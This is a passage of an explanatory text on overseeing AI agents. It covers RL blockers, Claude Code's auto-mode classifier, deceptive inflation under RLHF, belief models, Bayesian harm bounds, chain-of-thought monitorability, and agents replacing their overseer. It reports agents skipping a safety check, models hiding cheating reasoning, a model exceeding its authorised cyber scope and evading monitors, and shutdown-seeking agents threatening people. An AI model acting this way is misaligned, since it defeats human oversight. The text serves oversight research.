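In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tested whether the source of the training examples matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without entering water. They trained some Blockers on the moves of an agent that learned only by trial and error, and others on the moves of an agent that predicted the results of its moves and planned ahead. The table gives each Blocker's recall, the share of unsafe moves it blocked, and its precision, the share of its blocks that were correct.

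| Moves labelled by a person | Trial and error: recall | Trial and error: precision | Planning: recall | Planning: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 53% | 100% | 69.4% |
| 750 | 100% | 52% | 92% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 70% | 100% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

High recall can be misleading. With 500 labelled moves from the trial-and-error agent, the Blocker caught 98% of unsafe moves, but its accuracy was only 57%. Together these figures imply that about half of the test moves were unsafe and that the Blocker blocked about nine in ten of all test moves. Its precision would be far lower where harm is rare.

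High recall in the test did not prevent accidents in use, either. Prakash and colleagues used Blockers trained on 1,000 moves to oversee learning agents. The trial-and-error agent entered the water 157 times, compared with 188 times without a Blocker. The planning agent, which learned by trial and error after its planning phase, entered it 22 times, compared with 100 without a Blocker. Yet the Blocker trained on planned moves had missed nothing in the test. This is probably because a learning agent keeps reaching situations unlike those in the labelled data, as the Road Runner agent did. A test set drawn from the same early moves as the training data can't reveal that weakness.

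### A deployed overseer: Claude Code's auto mode

Large language models can avoid the labelling problem by applying written rules to cases that nobody has labelled. Anthropic took this approach with auto mode, which replaces permission requests in Claude Code with a model's verdicts. Its engineering post of March 2026 describes an overseer, called the transcript classifier, that runs on the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and follows a long set of instructions. The post doesn't describe training the classifier on recorded stops. Employees' refusals helped to supply test cases, while the classifier's human judgement comes from the rules people wrote and whatever Sonnet had already learned.

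The classifier doesn't check tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, or edits to files inside the project, which people can review and undo later. It does check shell commands, web requests, new helper agents and most other actions. More than twenty default rules define what it should block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, and searching for usable credentials. It must treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

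The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it objects, a second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
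| 52 real overeager actions | Missed stops | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed stops | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 false stops in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the second stage would be worth using unless a missed stop was more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false one. That tradeoff seems reasonable for routine coding, but Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about nine missed actions.

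The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands, partly so that neither can mislead it. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it received only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of all, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

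In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. So it ranked the outcomes roughly as people do but misjudged what the user had authorised. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

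*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the scope or the risk open. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that should have been stopped, partly because agents often reached the same result by editing project files, which the classifier never checks. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. A company whose engineers write vague instructions should still expect a miss rate above 17%.

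Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. *Permission modes*, a page in the product's documentation, lists Sonnet 5 as the default model and describes a stricter test for consent. A user who says "you can force-push" hasn't authorized the action unless they also name the branch. In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a comparison with human reviewers. It also reported that the classifier at first missed 12% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. These results don't replace the earlier 17% figure, because that came from agents overstepping in ordinary work and the later tests used different material.

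These error rates all concern single actions. Auto mode blocks actions but does not shut agents down. In March, repeated blocks could end a run that had no person to consult, but according to the current documentation, the agent in such a run cannot take the blocked action and keeps working. The overnight agent could therefore try one forbidden route after another until morning. The published results show little about how well a model would judge whether a whole session should end.

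### Does a good overseer make itself unnecessary?

If a model can judge an agent's conduct by human values, a developer could make the model's approval the agent's goal. The agent would then avoid harmful actions on its own, so an overseer would not need to stop it.

The objection is stronger against value inference than against imitation, because a value model ranks outcomes, as an agent's goal must. An imitator only accepts or rejects each action, so it can't rank two permitted actions, and an agent that aimed only to avoid being stopped could sit idle.

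Defenders of a separate overseer can answer that judging is easier than acting, at least when a catastrophe can be avoided at the last moment. The people who labelled frames for Saunders and colleagues only had to notice an imminent catastrophe and know a move that would avert it, which didn't require playing the games well. The experimenters had deliberately picked catastrophes of this kind. In Pong, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and a judge would need to understand the game much better to catch it.

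A judge can also have evidence that the agent lacked when it chose the action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing old build files and recompiling a program. Depending on instructions stored in the project, the command may remove only temporary files or delete the source code. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment, gives a language model a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the model objects.

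Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool hid destructive code, each paired with a harmless version. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, and Caper blocked only one of the 102 harmless versions. Models that read only the text of a command tended to block both versions. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false stops, while observing the effects in a sealed trial run reduced both. The advantage therefore came from better evidence, and an agent could gain some of it by running the same trial before acting. Caper can't undo effects outside the sealed environment, so Wu and colleagues disable network access during the trial.

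Evidence of this kind doesn't show what a user meant. Auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes about consent, which overeager agents also misjudge. Judging seems easier than acting when the harm is visible in the action or its results, but not much easier when the harm depends on whether someone gave permission.

Even so, a model that can judge well doesn't necessarily act well. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users could run their agents on Sonnet 4.6 when auto mode launched. The classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6, so the same model could propose a command in the middle of a long task and then block it when asked only whether the user had authorised it. Anthropic's published error rates don't separate out the cases where both ran on Sonnet 4.6, so they don't show how often a model catches its own mistakes.

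A stronger reply is that a value model is much safer as a check on plans than as a goal for the agent to optimise. Suppose the model rates one plan in a thousand as excellent when the plan is harmful. An agent that picks a plan for other reasons will choose one of these about one time in a thousand. An agent that searches 10,000 plans for the one with the highest rating will almost certainly find a harmful one and choose it.

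Keeping the judge out of the agent's goal doesn't fully remove this pressure. The Road Runner agent's goal was to score points, but deaths the Blocker missed earned points, so ordinary training led the agent to them. A developer who trains new agents under an existing overseer, or on its verdicts, risks the same result. A deployed agent may not be learning this way, but it can retry. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and each miss is independent, an agent that tries three harmful routes has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. This is a pessimistic case, because most agents will look for a safe route after a block, as Anthropic instructs them to.

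An overseer's limited power to act also limits the harm from errors in its value model. If the model gives too little weight to databases, the overseer will let through some risky commands that an agent happens to propose. An agent that pursued the same model as its goal would look for databases it could sacrifice to make reports faster. Most overseers do have some power, however. The Blocker in Pong could replace each forbidden move with "up", which was always safe there, but a coding agent's overseer may have no such harmless substitute.

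If a developer could show that a value model stayed accurate even when an agent searched hard for its errors, the model could serve as the agent's goal, and these replies wouldn't justify a separate overseer. A developer who believes they have such a model could still try it as an overseer first, since a false stop usually leads to one retry and leaves a record for people to check. A missed stop leaves no such record, so a log with few stops wouldn't prove that the model was ready.

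## When the overseer is wrong about the agent

An overseer with perfect values can still fail to be vigilant. Vigilance, as Carey and Everitt define it, depends on what the agent will actually do, which the overseer usually can't observe.

Suppose two coding agents have identical logs so far. Both have copied a table out of the production database and are about to delete the original, but one always checks the copy before deleting anything and the other never does. Even an overseer with perfect values will give both the same verdict, because it sees the same log. If it lets both continue, it fails to be vigilant over the careless agent, and if it stops both, it is vigilant but ends a run that was going well. Whether an overseer is vigilant therefore depends partly on the agent, so a company can lose vigilance by installing a new version of its agent, even if the overseer stays the same.

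### Mistakes about goals, abilities, past actions and future behaviour

An overseer can be wrong about the agent's *goals*. When the overnight agent searches for a token, it may be trying to finish the slow report or to copy customer data. Anyone who mistakes one goal for the other will wrongly predict what the agent does after the overseer blocks the search, since an agent that is only trying to finish the report may accept another way to finish it.

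An overseer can be wrong about the agent's *abilities*. If it wrongly rates an agent as unable to escape its test environment, it will treat probing the network as harmless. These mistakes are likely to become more common as models improve, because estimates of ability tend to come from tests of earlier models. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder."

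Mistakes about *past actions*, such as taking the production database for a test copy, are the easiest to correct because the evidence is usually on disk, where the overseer can check it. The Caper system runs a command in a sealed environment before approving it, so it can observe the command's effects instead of guessing them.

Finally, the overseer can know all of this and still be wrong about the agent's *future policy*, because an agent may behave differently in circumstances that look alike. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models would attack targets outside the authorised scope in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the scope in its reasoning and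 exceeded it anyway, but it exceeded the scope much less often when the testers told it that anything not on the list was out of scope.

An overseer that applied the old model's rate to the new model would have underestimated the odds of an attack by a factor of about six. It would also have needed the user's wording of the task.

An agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a training method cut the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that models getting better at recognising tests might have confounded the result. If an agent does behave better in tests, an overseer given the measured rate will underestimate how often the agent misbehaves in real work.

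### The opened credential file

Evidence can correct some of these mistakes, and a hypothetical case shows which ones. Say that reckless agents open credential files (files holding passwords and access tokens) in 50% of their runs, and careful agents do so in 5%. If 10% of agents are reckless, then an overseer that sees an agent open such a file should conclude

$$P(\text{reckless}\mid\text{opened})=\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.05}\approx 53\%.$$

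For simplicity, we assume that a reckless agent does harm unless it is stopped, that a careful one never does, and that failing to stop a reckless agent is four times as bad as stopping a careful one. The overseer should then stop any agent that is more than 20% likely to be reckless, so it should stop this one.

An overseer with the same values and the same log, but which believes that only 0.1% of agents are reckless, estimates a 1% chance that this agent is reckless and lets the run continue. An overseer can just as easily make the opposite error. If only 0.1% of agents are reckless and the overseer believes that 10% are, it stops every agent that opens a credential file, even though 99% of those agents are careful. The table counts only the runs, out of 100,000, in which an agent opens such a file.

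| Reckless agents, in fact | Reckless agents, as the overseer believes | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Stop | 5,000 correct stops, 4,500 false stops |
| 10% | 0.1% | Continue | 5,000 missed stops |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Continue | 50 missed stops |
| 0.1% | 10% | Stop | 50 correct stops, 4,995 false stops |

If failing to stop the agent when necessary is counted as four times as bad as stopping it unnecessarily, the trusting overseer loses 20,000 units where an accurate one would have lost 4,500. The suspicious overseer loses 4,995 units where an accurate one would have lost 200.

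Ordinary development could lead an overseer to expect too many reckless agents or too few. Harmful runs are rare, so developers seek them out, and a training set in which one agent in ten is reckless may teach the overseer that this is the normal rate. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a developer who knows both rates can correct for the difference by dividing the overseer's odds that an agent is reckless by 111. An overseer could learn to expect too few from a company's own records, which will label few agents as reckless if an earlier overseer missed most of them.

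The effect of a wrong starting rate fades as evidence accumulates. Each further run in which the agent opens a credential file multiplies the odds of recklessness by ten, so the trusting overseer's estimate rises from 1% to 9% after the second run and to 50% after the third. It then orders a stop, two runs too late. This correction depends on each run being a separate piece of evidence. If a project keeps its passwords in the same file as its ordinary settings, careful agents will open that file every time, and three openings are little more evidence of recklessness than one.

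A wrong likelihood is worse than a wrong starting rate. Suppose the overseer has the right starting rate of 10% but believes that careful agents open credential files in half their runs, just as reckless agents do. Seeing an agent open one then tells the overseer nothing about which kind it is, so the overseer stays at 10% however often it happens. After three such runs, an accurate overseer would be 99% sure that the agent was reckless, while this one would still let it continue. Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help, because the overseer misinterprets it. More evidence also doesn't help an overseer that starts by giving recklessness zero probability, because each update multiplies that probability and leaves it at zero.

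(An agent can make similar mistakes about its overseer, which matters when it decides whether to wait for a verdict.)

### When verdicts also train the agent

So far, the overseer's mistakes have not affected how the agent behaves. That changes if a developer uses the overseer's verdicts as training feedback. The agent then learns to do whatever the overseer approves, including any bad behavior approved by mistake.

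*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model on people's preferences. A person compares two runs and picks the better one, the developer fits a model of value to many such choices, and the agent learns to score well on that model. The standard method assumes that the person saw everything in both runs. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the person sees only part of each run, such as a log, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to that belief. With enough comparisons, the fitted model then measures how good each run looks to the person, and the agent learns to produce runs that look good.

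Write $J$ for how good an agent's behaviour really is on average and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a run (counting zero when they don't), and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate one. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Compare an agent that looks as good as possible with one that really is as good as possible, and suppose that neither manages both. The agent trained on looks has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. The equation then leaves only two ways to make up the difference, and at least one must apply:

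- *Deceptive inflation*: $E^+$ is higher, so the person overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: $E^-$ is lower, so the person underestimates the agent less, but the agent has given up real value to achieve this.

The proof needs the same events always to produce the same log. It doesn't need the agent to intend anything.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs graphics software. The agent can run the installer normally, in which case a failure puts an error in the log, or it can discard the error messages. A successful installation looks the same either way. When the log is empty, the person isn't sure whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, using invented figures, that the person rates no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −2, and a hidden failure at −6. If they think there is a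 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, they rate it at −0.6. Hiding the error then looks better than showing it, although it is three times as bad. If they put the chance above one in three, showing the error looks better.

More suspicion doesn't always help, though. In another of their examples, the standard installer for a programming library writes nothing when it succeeds, and the agent can produce a long report that the person would rather not read. If the person doubts that an empty log means success, the agent learns to write the report every time, which is overjustification. If the person is too trusting, the agent learns to skip the installation, because doing nothing also leaves an empty log.

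An overnight coding agent could learn similar habits from an overseer that penalised errors in the log. The problem may well be worse than in the theory, where the log depends only on what happened. A coding agent writes some of its own log, so it could deliberately influence the verdict.

OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a more capable model's written reasoning during training. The model often wrote openly that it meant to cheat on its programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to leave them out and kept cheating.

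Lang and colleagues point out that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. The person could then give correct feedback without looking at the log. The paper calls this case unrealistic, but it shows that the problem comes from the person's beliefs about the agent, since their values are correct throughout.

### Working out what the judge believed

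A developer who can't give people complete information could instead account for their mistaken beliefs. Suppose an engineer labels a past run "allowed" because they mistook the production database for a test copy. An overseer trained on the label alone may learn that restructuring production databases is fine. If the developer knows what the engineer believed, the overseer can instead learn the correct lesson, that restructuring a test copy is fine. A *belief model* is an explicit account of what a judge thinks the agent did, as distinct from what it actually did.

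Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four small versions of their installation examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method did not find the best behaviour in any of the four. A method that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

Both the failure and the luck came from what the paper calls *ambiguity*. A successful installation gives the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the person's choices. A value model that strongly favours switching off the messages fits those choices as well as the correct model does. No amount of feedback will distinguish the two models, even if the developer knows the person's beliefs perfectly.

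*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) made belief models more realistic. People notice features, such as whether code works or contains a security hole, but don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events on a server. In the paper's model, the real value of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's score uses the same weights, but applies them to the features they *believe* are present.

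In one of their examples, a person reviews an agent's code and misses a security hole. If the person never recognises a hole in any code, their scores contain no information about how much they mind holes, and a learner could even conclude that the person likes them. Adding one piece of code in which the person does spot the hole fixes this. Suppose they give 4 points to working code that they think is safe and −6 to working code in which they see a hole, so the hole must be worth −10. If the developer knows that the code with 4 points also contained a hole, the learner can use the person's own values to correct its score to −6.

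The people labelling runs for a shutdown overseer can therefore misjudge some of them, as long as they recognise each kind of harm some of the time. If none of them ever realises that an agent's token was issued for another purpose, their labels can't show how much they would object. A developer could have some runs investigated thoroughly and combine those verdicts with less thorough ones based on logs, as Lang and colleagues also suggest.

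All of this assumes that the developer knows what people believed, and in practice they would have only an estimate. Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake in the estimate does limited damage, provided that no ambiguity remains. If the assumed beliefs are off by at most a small amount $\rho$, the error in the inferred values $\tilde{G}$ satisfies

$$\lVert \tilde{G}-G\rVert \le \rho\,\lVert G\rVert\,Q,$$

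where $G$ is the true value of each run and $Q$ depends on how clearly the judge's beliefs separate good runs from bad ones.

$Q$ can be very large. Suppose the reviewer barely notices security holes, so that a hole worth −10 lowers their score by only 0.1, as if they perceived one hundredth of it. A developer who assumes they perceive two hundredths is only slightly wrong about their beliefs, but will infer that the hole is worth −5.

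Lang and Forré instead require only that the developer's belief model be broad enough to *cover* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. The model doesn't have to be nearly right. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the developer can recover the person's values exactly without knowing what the person believed. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. In their example, a person watches a hand press a button on a small grid from an angle that hides some positions. A model that assumes mirror-image scenes are equally good recovers the person's values, while a broader one that drops this assumption can't.

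The paper leaves the case of a model that only nearly covers the truth to future work. It also sketches how a developer might build a covering model, by having a language model represent each log as the human judge would understand it. The developer could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might share people's blind spots. The paper presents this as a preliminary proposal, and it isn't obvious that a model asked to imitate a confused engineer would be confused about the same things.

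### Hedging over many theories

An overseer that can't tell which account of the agent is right could keep several and act cautiously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world, where one unknown member is right. If the overseer averaged their predictions, the other members could outvote the one who is right. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safe, but a single far-fetched theory could block everything. They propose weighting each theory by how well it has explained the data.

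Let $P(i\mid D)$ be the weight on theory $i$ after seeing data $D$, and let $P(i^*)$ be the weight that the true theory had at the start. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm under the true theory}) \;\le\; \frac{\max_i\; P(i\mid D)\times P(\text{harm under theory } i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

This holds at every moment and for every action the agent might propose. It works because the true theory loses weight only when the data are misleading, and the chance that its weight *ever* falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. As long as the weight stays above that level, dividing by $\delta P(i^*)$ makes up for any weight the theory has lost.

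The multiplier can be large enough to make the bound useless. Suppose the true theory started with a weight of 0.01 and the developer accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, so $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound is then 2,000 times the largest weighted estimate of harm. If the leading theory has 95% of the weight and puts the risk of harm from a command at one in 10,000, the bound is 19%. If a theory with 1% of the weight puts that risk at 50%, the bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

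Bengio and colleagues prove a tighter bound without the multiplier. The overseer ranks the theories from most to least likely and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(i^*)$, which is 0.0005 here, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always remains among those kept. The overseer can therefore use the highest estimate of harm from any remaining theory as its bound. In the last example, the bound falls from 10 to 0.5, assuming that no other remaining theory predicts more harm.

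This kind of hedging would protect the trusting overseer in the credential-file case, but it would also cause many false stops. That overseer gave recklessness a starting probability of 0.1%. With $\delta$ at 0.05, guarding against a reckless agent requires it to keep every theory with a weight of about 0.00005 or more. Recklessness starts well above that level, so the overseer would stop every new agent immediately.

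An agent could overcome this by working in a sealed test environment. Each run in which it leaves credential files alone roughly halves the odds that it is reckless, and five such runs bring those odds below the cutoff. A reckless agent would complete five clean runs about 3% of the time, which is within the 5% that the developer accepted. However, a careful agent that happens to open one credential file needs about four more clean runs to offset this.

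The paper's only experiment shows the same tension. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with different payoffs, and the game ended in an explosion if a payoff was too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the overseer rejected almost every choice, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few choices and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler overseer that averaged the theories' predictions. The simpler overseer avoided explosions altogether when its threshold was strict enough, but only the paper's overseer comes with a guarantee.

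Even an overseer that had the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per choice. Over 25 choices, the chance of at least one explosion can reach 93%. An overnight agent that runs 2,000 commands, each with a 0.1% risk of harm, would cause harm on about 86% of nights.

The guarantee also holds only if one of the overseer's theories is true. Suppose the overseer considers just two theories, that an agent is reckless and that it is careful, but the agent is careful during tests and reckless otherwise. After enough tests, the overseer will put almost all its weight on "careful" and drop "reckless" from the list. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the weight settles on whichever theories come closest to the truth. Those theories best predict what the overseer has seen, but they may be badly wrong about a harm it hasn't seen yet.

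Adding a theory that the agent behaves well only in tests would restore the guarantee. But test results alone can't distinguish such an agent from a careful one, so the new theory would never lose weight relative to the theory that the agent is careful. The overseer might then keep stopping a harmless agent indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when someone records it. Their predictions are identical as long as the recording works.

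Covering belief models have much the same problem, because a broader set of possibilities is more likely to include the truth but harder to narrow down. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce false stops. They leave open how to calculate the weights for realistic theories and how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates them. A company could use a more modest version of the idea today by listing a few ways its agent might be dangerous and checking whether the evidence has ruled each one out. This would carry no guarantee, but it would catch an overseer that had never considered them.

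### How much of an agent's reasoning an overseer can read

Most current agents write out some of their reasoning before they act, and this *chain of thought* is one of the few sources of evidence about what they will do next. An overseer that reads "I'll use the other token" can stop the agent before it uses it. OpenAI relies on monitors that read this reasoning, while the overseer in Claude Code deliberately ignores the agent's explanations.

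In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to passages from its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how far the model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to an extract from the card in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested this both under ordinary conditions and while encouraging the model to evade its monitors.

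Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter their reasoning. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra acted without writing any reasoning.

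This changes how much an overseer should infer from clean reasoning. Suppose incriminating reasoning used to appear in 80% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. Clean reasoning would then lower a 10% suspicion to about 2%. If incriminating reasoning now appears in only 30% of harmful runs, clean reasoning should lower the same suspicion only to about 7%. An overseer that hasn't been updated will still estimate 2%, and if its shutdown threshold is 5%, it will let the agent continue when it should shut the agent down. These figures are invented, but any overseer tuned on an older model's reasoning could make this mistake with a newer model.

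The finding doesn't show that Astra deceives its users. OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. That would justify an overseer being less suspicious of Astra at the start. But if the warnings depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning is harder to read would draw fewer of them anyway. Inc. Russia describes a later OpenAI study in which models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors in some tests.

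The trend may continue anyway. The study attributes the decline partly to design choices and the cost of computation. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes it as better at evading these monitors in some tests and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

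OpenAI is looking into other evidence, including the model's internal activity. It has also told two members of Congress that it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities", Bensinger reports. Until something replaces readable reasoning, an overseer will have to rely more on the agent's actions, which are harder to disguise but come later. It would detect the borrowed token only when the agent tried to use it, and might have only the length of a single command to order a stop.

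## Keeping the agent from influencing the verdict

An overseer learns about an agent mostly from things the agent produces, such as its commands, its log and the files it changes. That gives the agent some influence over its own verdict, even if nobody intended it. The verdict can go wrong in four ways:

- *Shaped evidence.* The agent affects what the overseer sees. Deceptive inflation, where an agent discards its error messages, is one example.
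- *Persuasion.* The overseer has the facts, but the agent talks it into the wrong conclusion. The overnight agent might write that borrowing the token is standard practice at the company.
- *Replacement.* The verdict comes from something other than the overseer, because the agent has put a substitute in its place.
- *Leniency.* The overseer is already inclined to spare the agent, which doesn't have to do anything.

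Restricting the agent can help with the first three. It can't cure leniency, because the fault lies in the overseer.

### The robot operator

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, described the replacement problem in 2017. Designers usually define a correction as an event, such as a button press or an encoded signal, and have a human operator watch the agent and press the button when necessary. Even an agent with no reason to manipulate the operator could replace them with a robot that presses the button in exactly the same circumstances. Because the correction is defined only as the press, the agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer either arrangement.

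Being indifferent to replacing the operator with a robot doesn't make the agent likely to do it. Building a robot takes resources, the operator may know things the agent wants to learn, and even a rough aversion to harming people would discourage it. But Armstrong also lists reasons the agent might do it. An agent that wants to keep the button working might consider a robot the prudent choice because people die. It might also find it easier to have a robot extract what the operator knows than to wait for the operator to reveal it.

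The agent might also replace the engineer with a robot to get the verdict sooner. Suppose the engineer will decide at dawn whether the night's work should have gone into speed or reliability, and each is equally likely. The agent scores 10 if it spent the night on the right one and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 5. If it installs a robot that decides at dusk by tossing a coin, it knows what to work on and scores 10. The robot is as likely as the engineer to pick speed, so a rule against biasing the decision wouldn't prevent the swap.

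Even a perfect substitute is a problem because it matches the operator only until the operator's views change. If the company tightens its rules the next day, the robot will keep applying the old ones. As with the chatbot that inverts its user's requests, the results may look fine even though nobody is in control.

### When the operator is a model from the start

A learned overseer is easier for an agent to replace than a human one because it is already a program. Sending the agent's actions to a different model may take only one change to a settings file. The swap hurts nobody, so an aversion to harming people wouldn't prevent it. The agent might even have an innocent reason, such as replacing a slow overseer so that tests finish sooner.

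One reply to Armstrong is that developers can define the operator properly. This is easier in one respect when the operator is a model rather than a person, because a developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them. The shutdown controller can then reject verdicts from any model whose fingerprint doesn't match. But changing the model's instructions or editing the log it reads can also change its verdict, so the developer has to protect those too.

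The definition must also allow for legitimate replacements. Anthropic has moved Claude Code's classifier from one model to another, and a definition tied to the old model would have ruled that out. A better definition is "whichever model the company has approved". The overseer's security then depends on who can give that approval.

Another suggestion is to define the operator as whoever created the agent. This works badly for coding agents because they launch helper programs. The agent creates these helpers, so they would take orders from the agent rather than the company.

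The company could instead secure the overseer by running it on a machine that the agent can't reach. This works even if the agent has no concept of an operator. The company also has to stop the agent from bypassing the overseer. Anthropic describes a case where an agent's deployment command failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Claude Code users can also set rules that approve certain commands before they reach the classifier. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code drops any such rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code.

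A capable enough agent might still get past the barrier, as Soares and colleagues warned, but separation prevents the easy swaps and costs little.

### An agent that wants to be stopped

An agent might also try to push the verdict toward shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the agent had done something useful. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that learned to hack would open the safe and switch itself off, so the safe would act as a tripwire.

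Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define and reward than a goal like human flourishing. Having shutdown as a goal also gives the agent less reason to keep gathering resources, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can always put more effort into checking the count.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection to shutdown-seeking agents, which is that they would manipulate people into shutting them down. A commenter on the online draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper strengthened the objection by arguing that if a task is hard, the easiest way for the agent to get shut down may be to do something terrible. An agent that threatens people to get money risks being shut down before it gets any, but that risk doesn't deter an agent that wants to be shut down. Another commenter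 replied that people should commit to shutting the agent down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose its work, but could build a better version.

In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since the agent would shut down. This overlooks what the agent might do to get itself shut down. The published paper instead treats such behaviour as a sign that the designers built the barriers badly. Because the agent ends up switched off, the designers can fix the barriers and try again. One fix is a "slow shutdown", which leaves a misbehaving agent running for a while with too little computing power to do anything.

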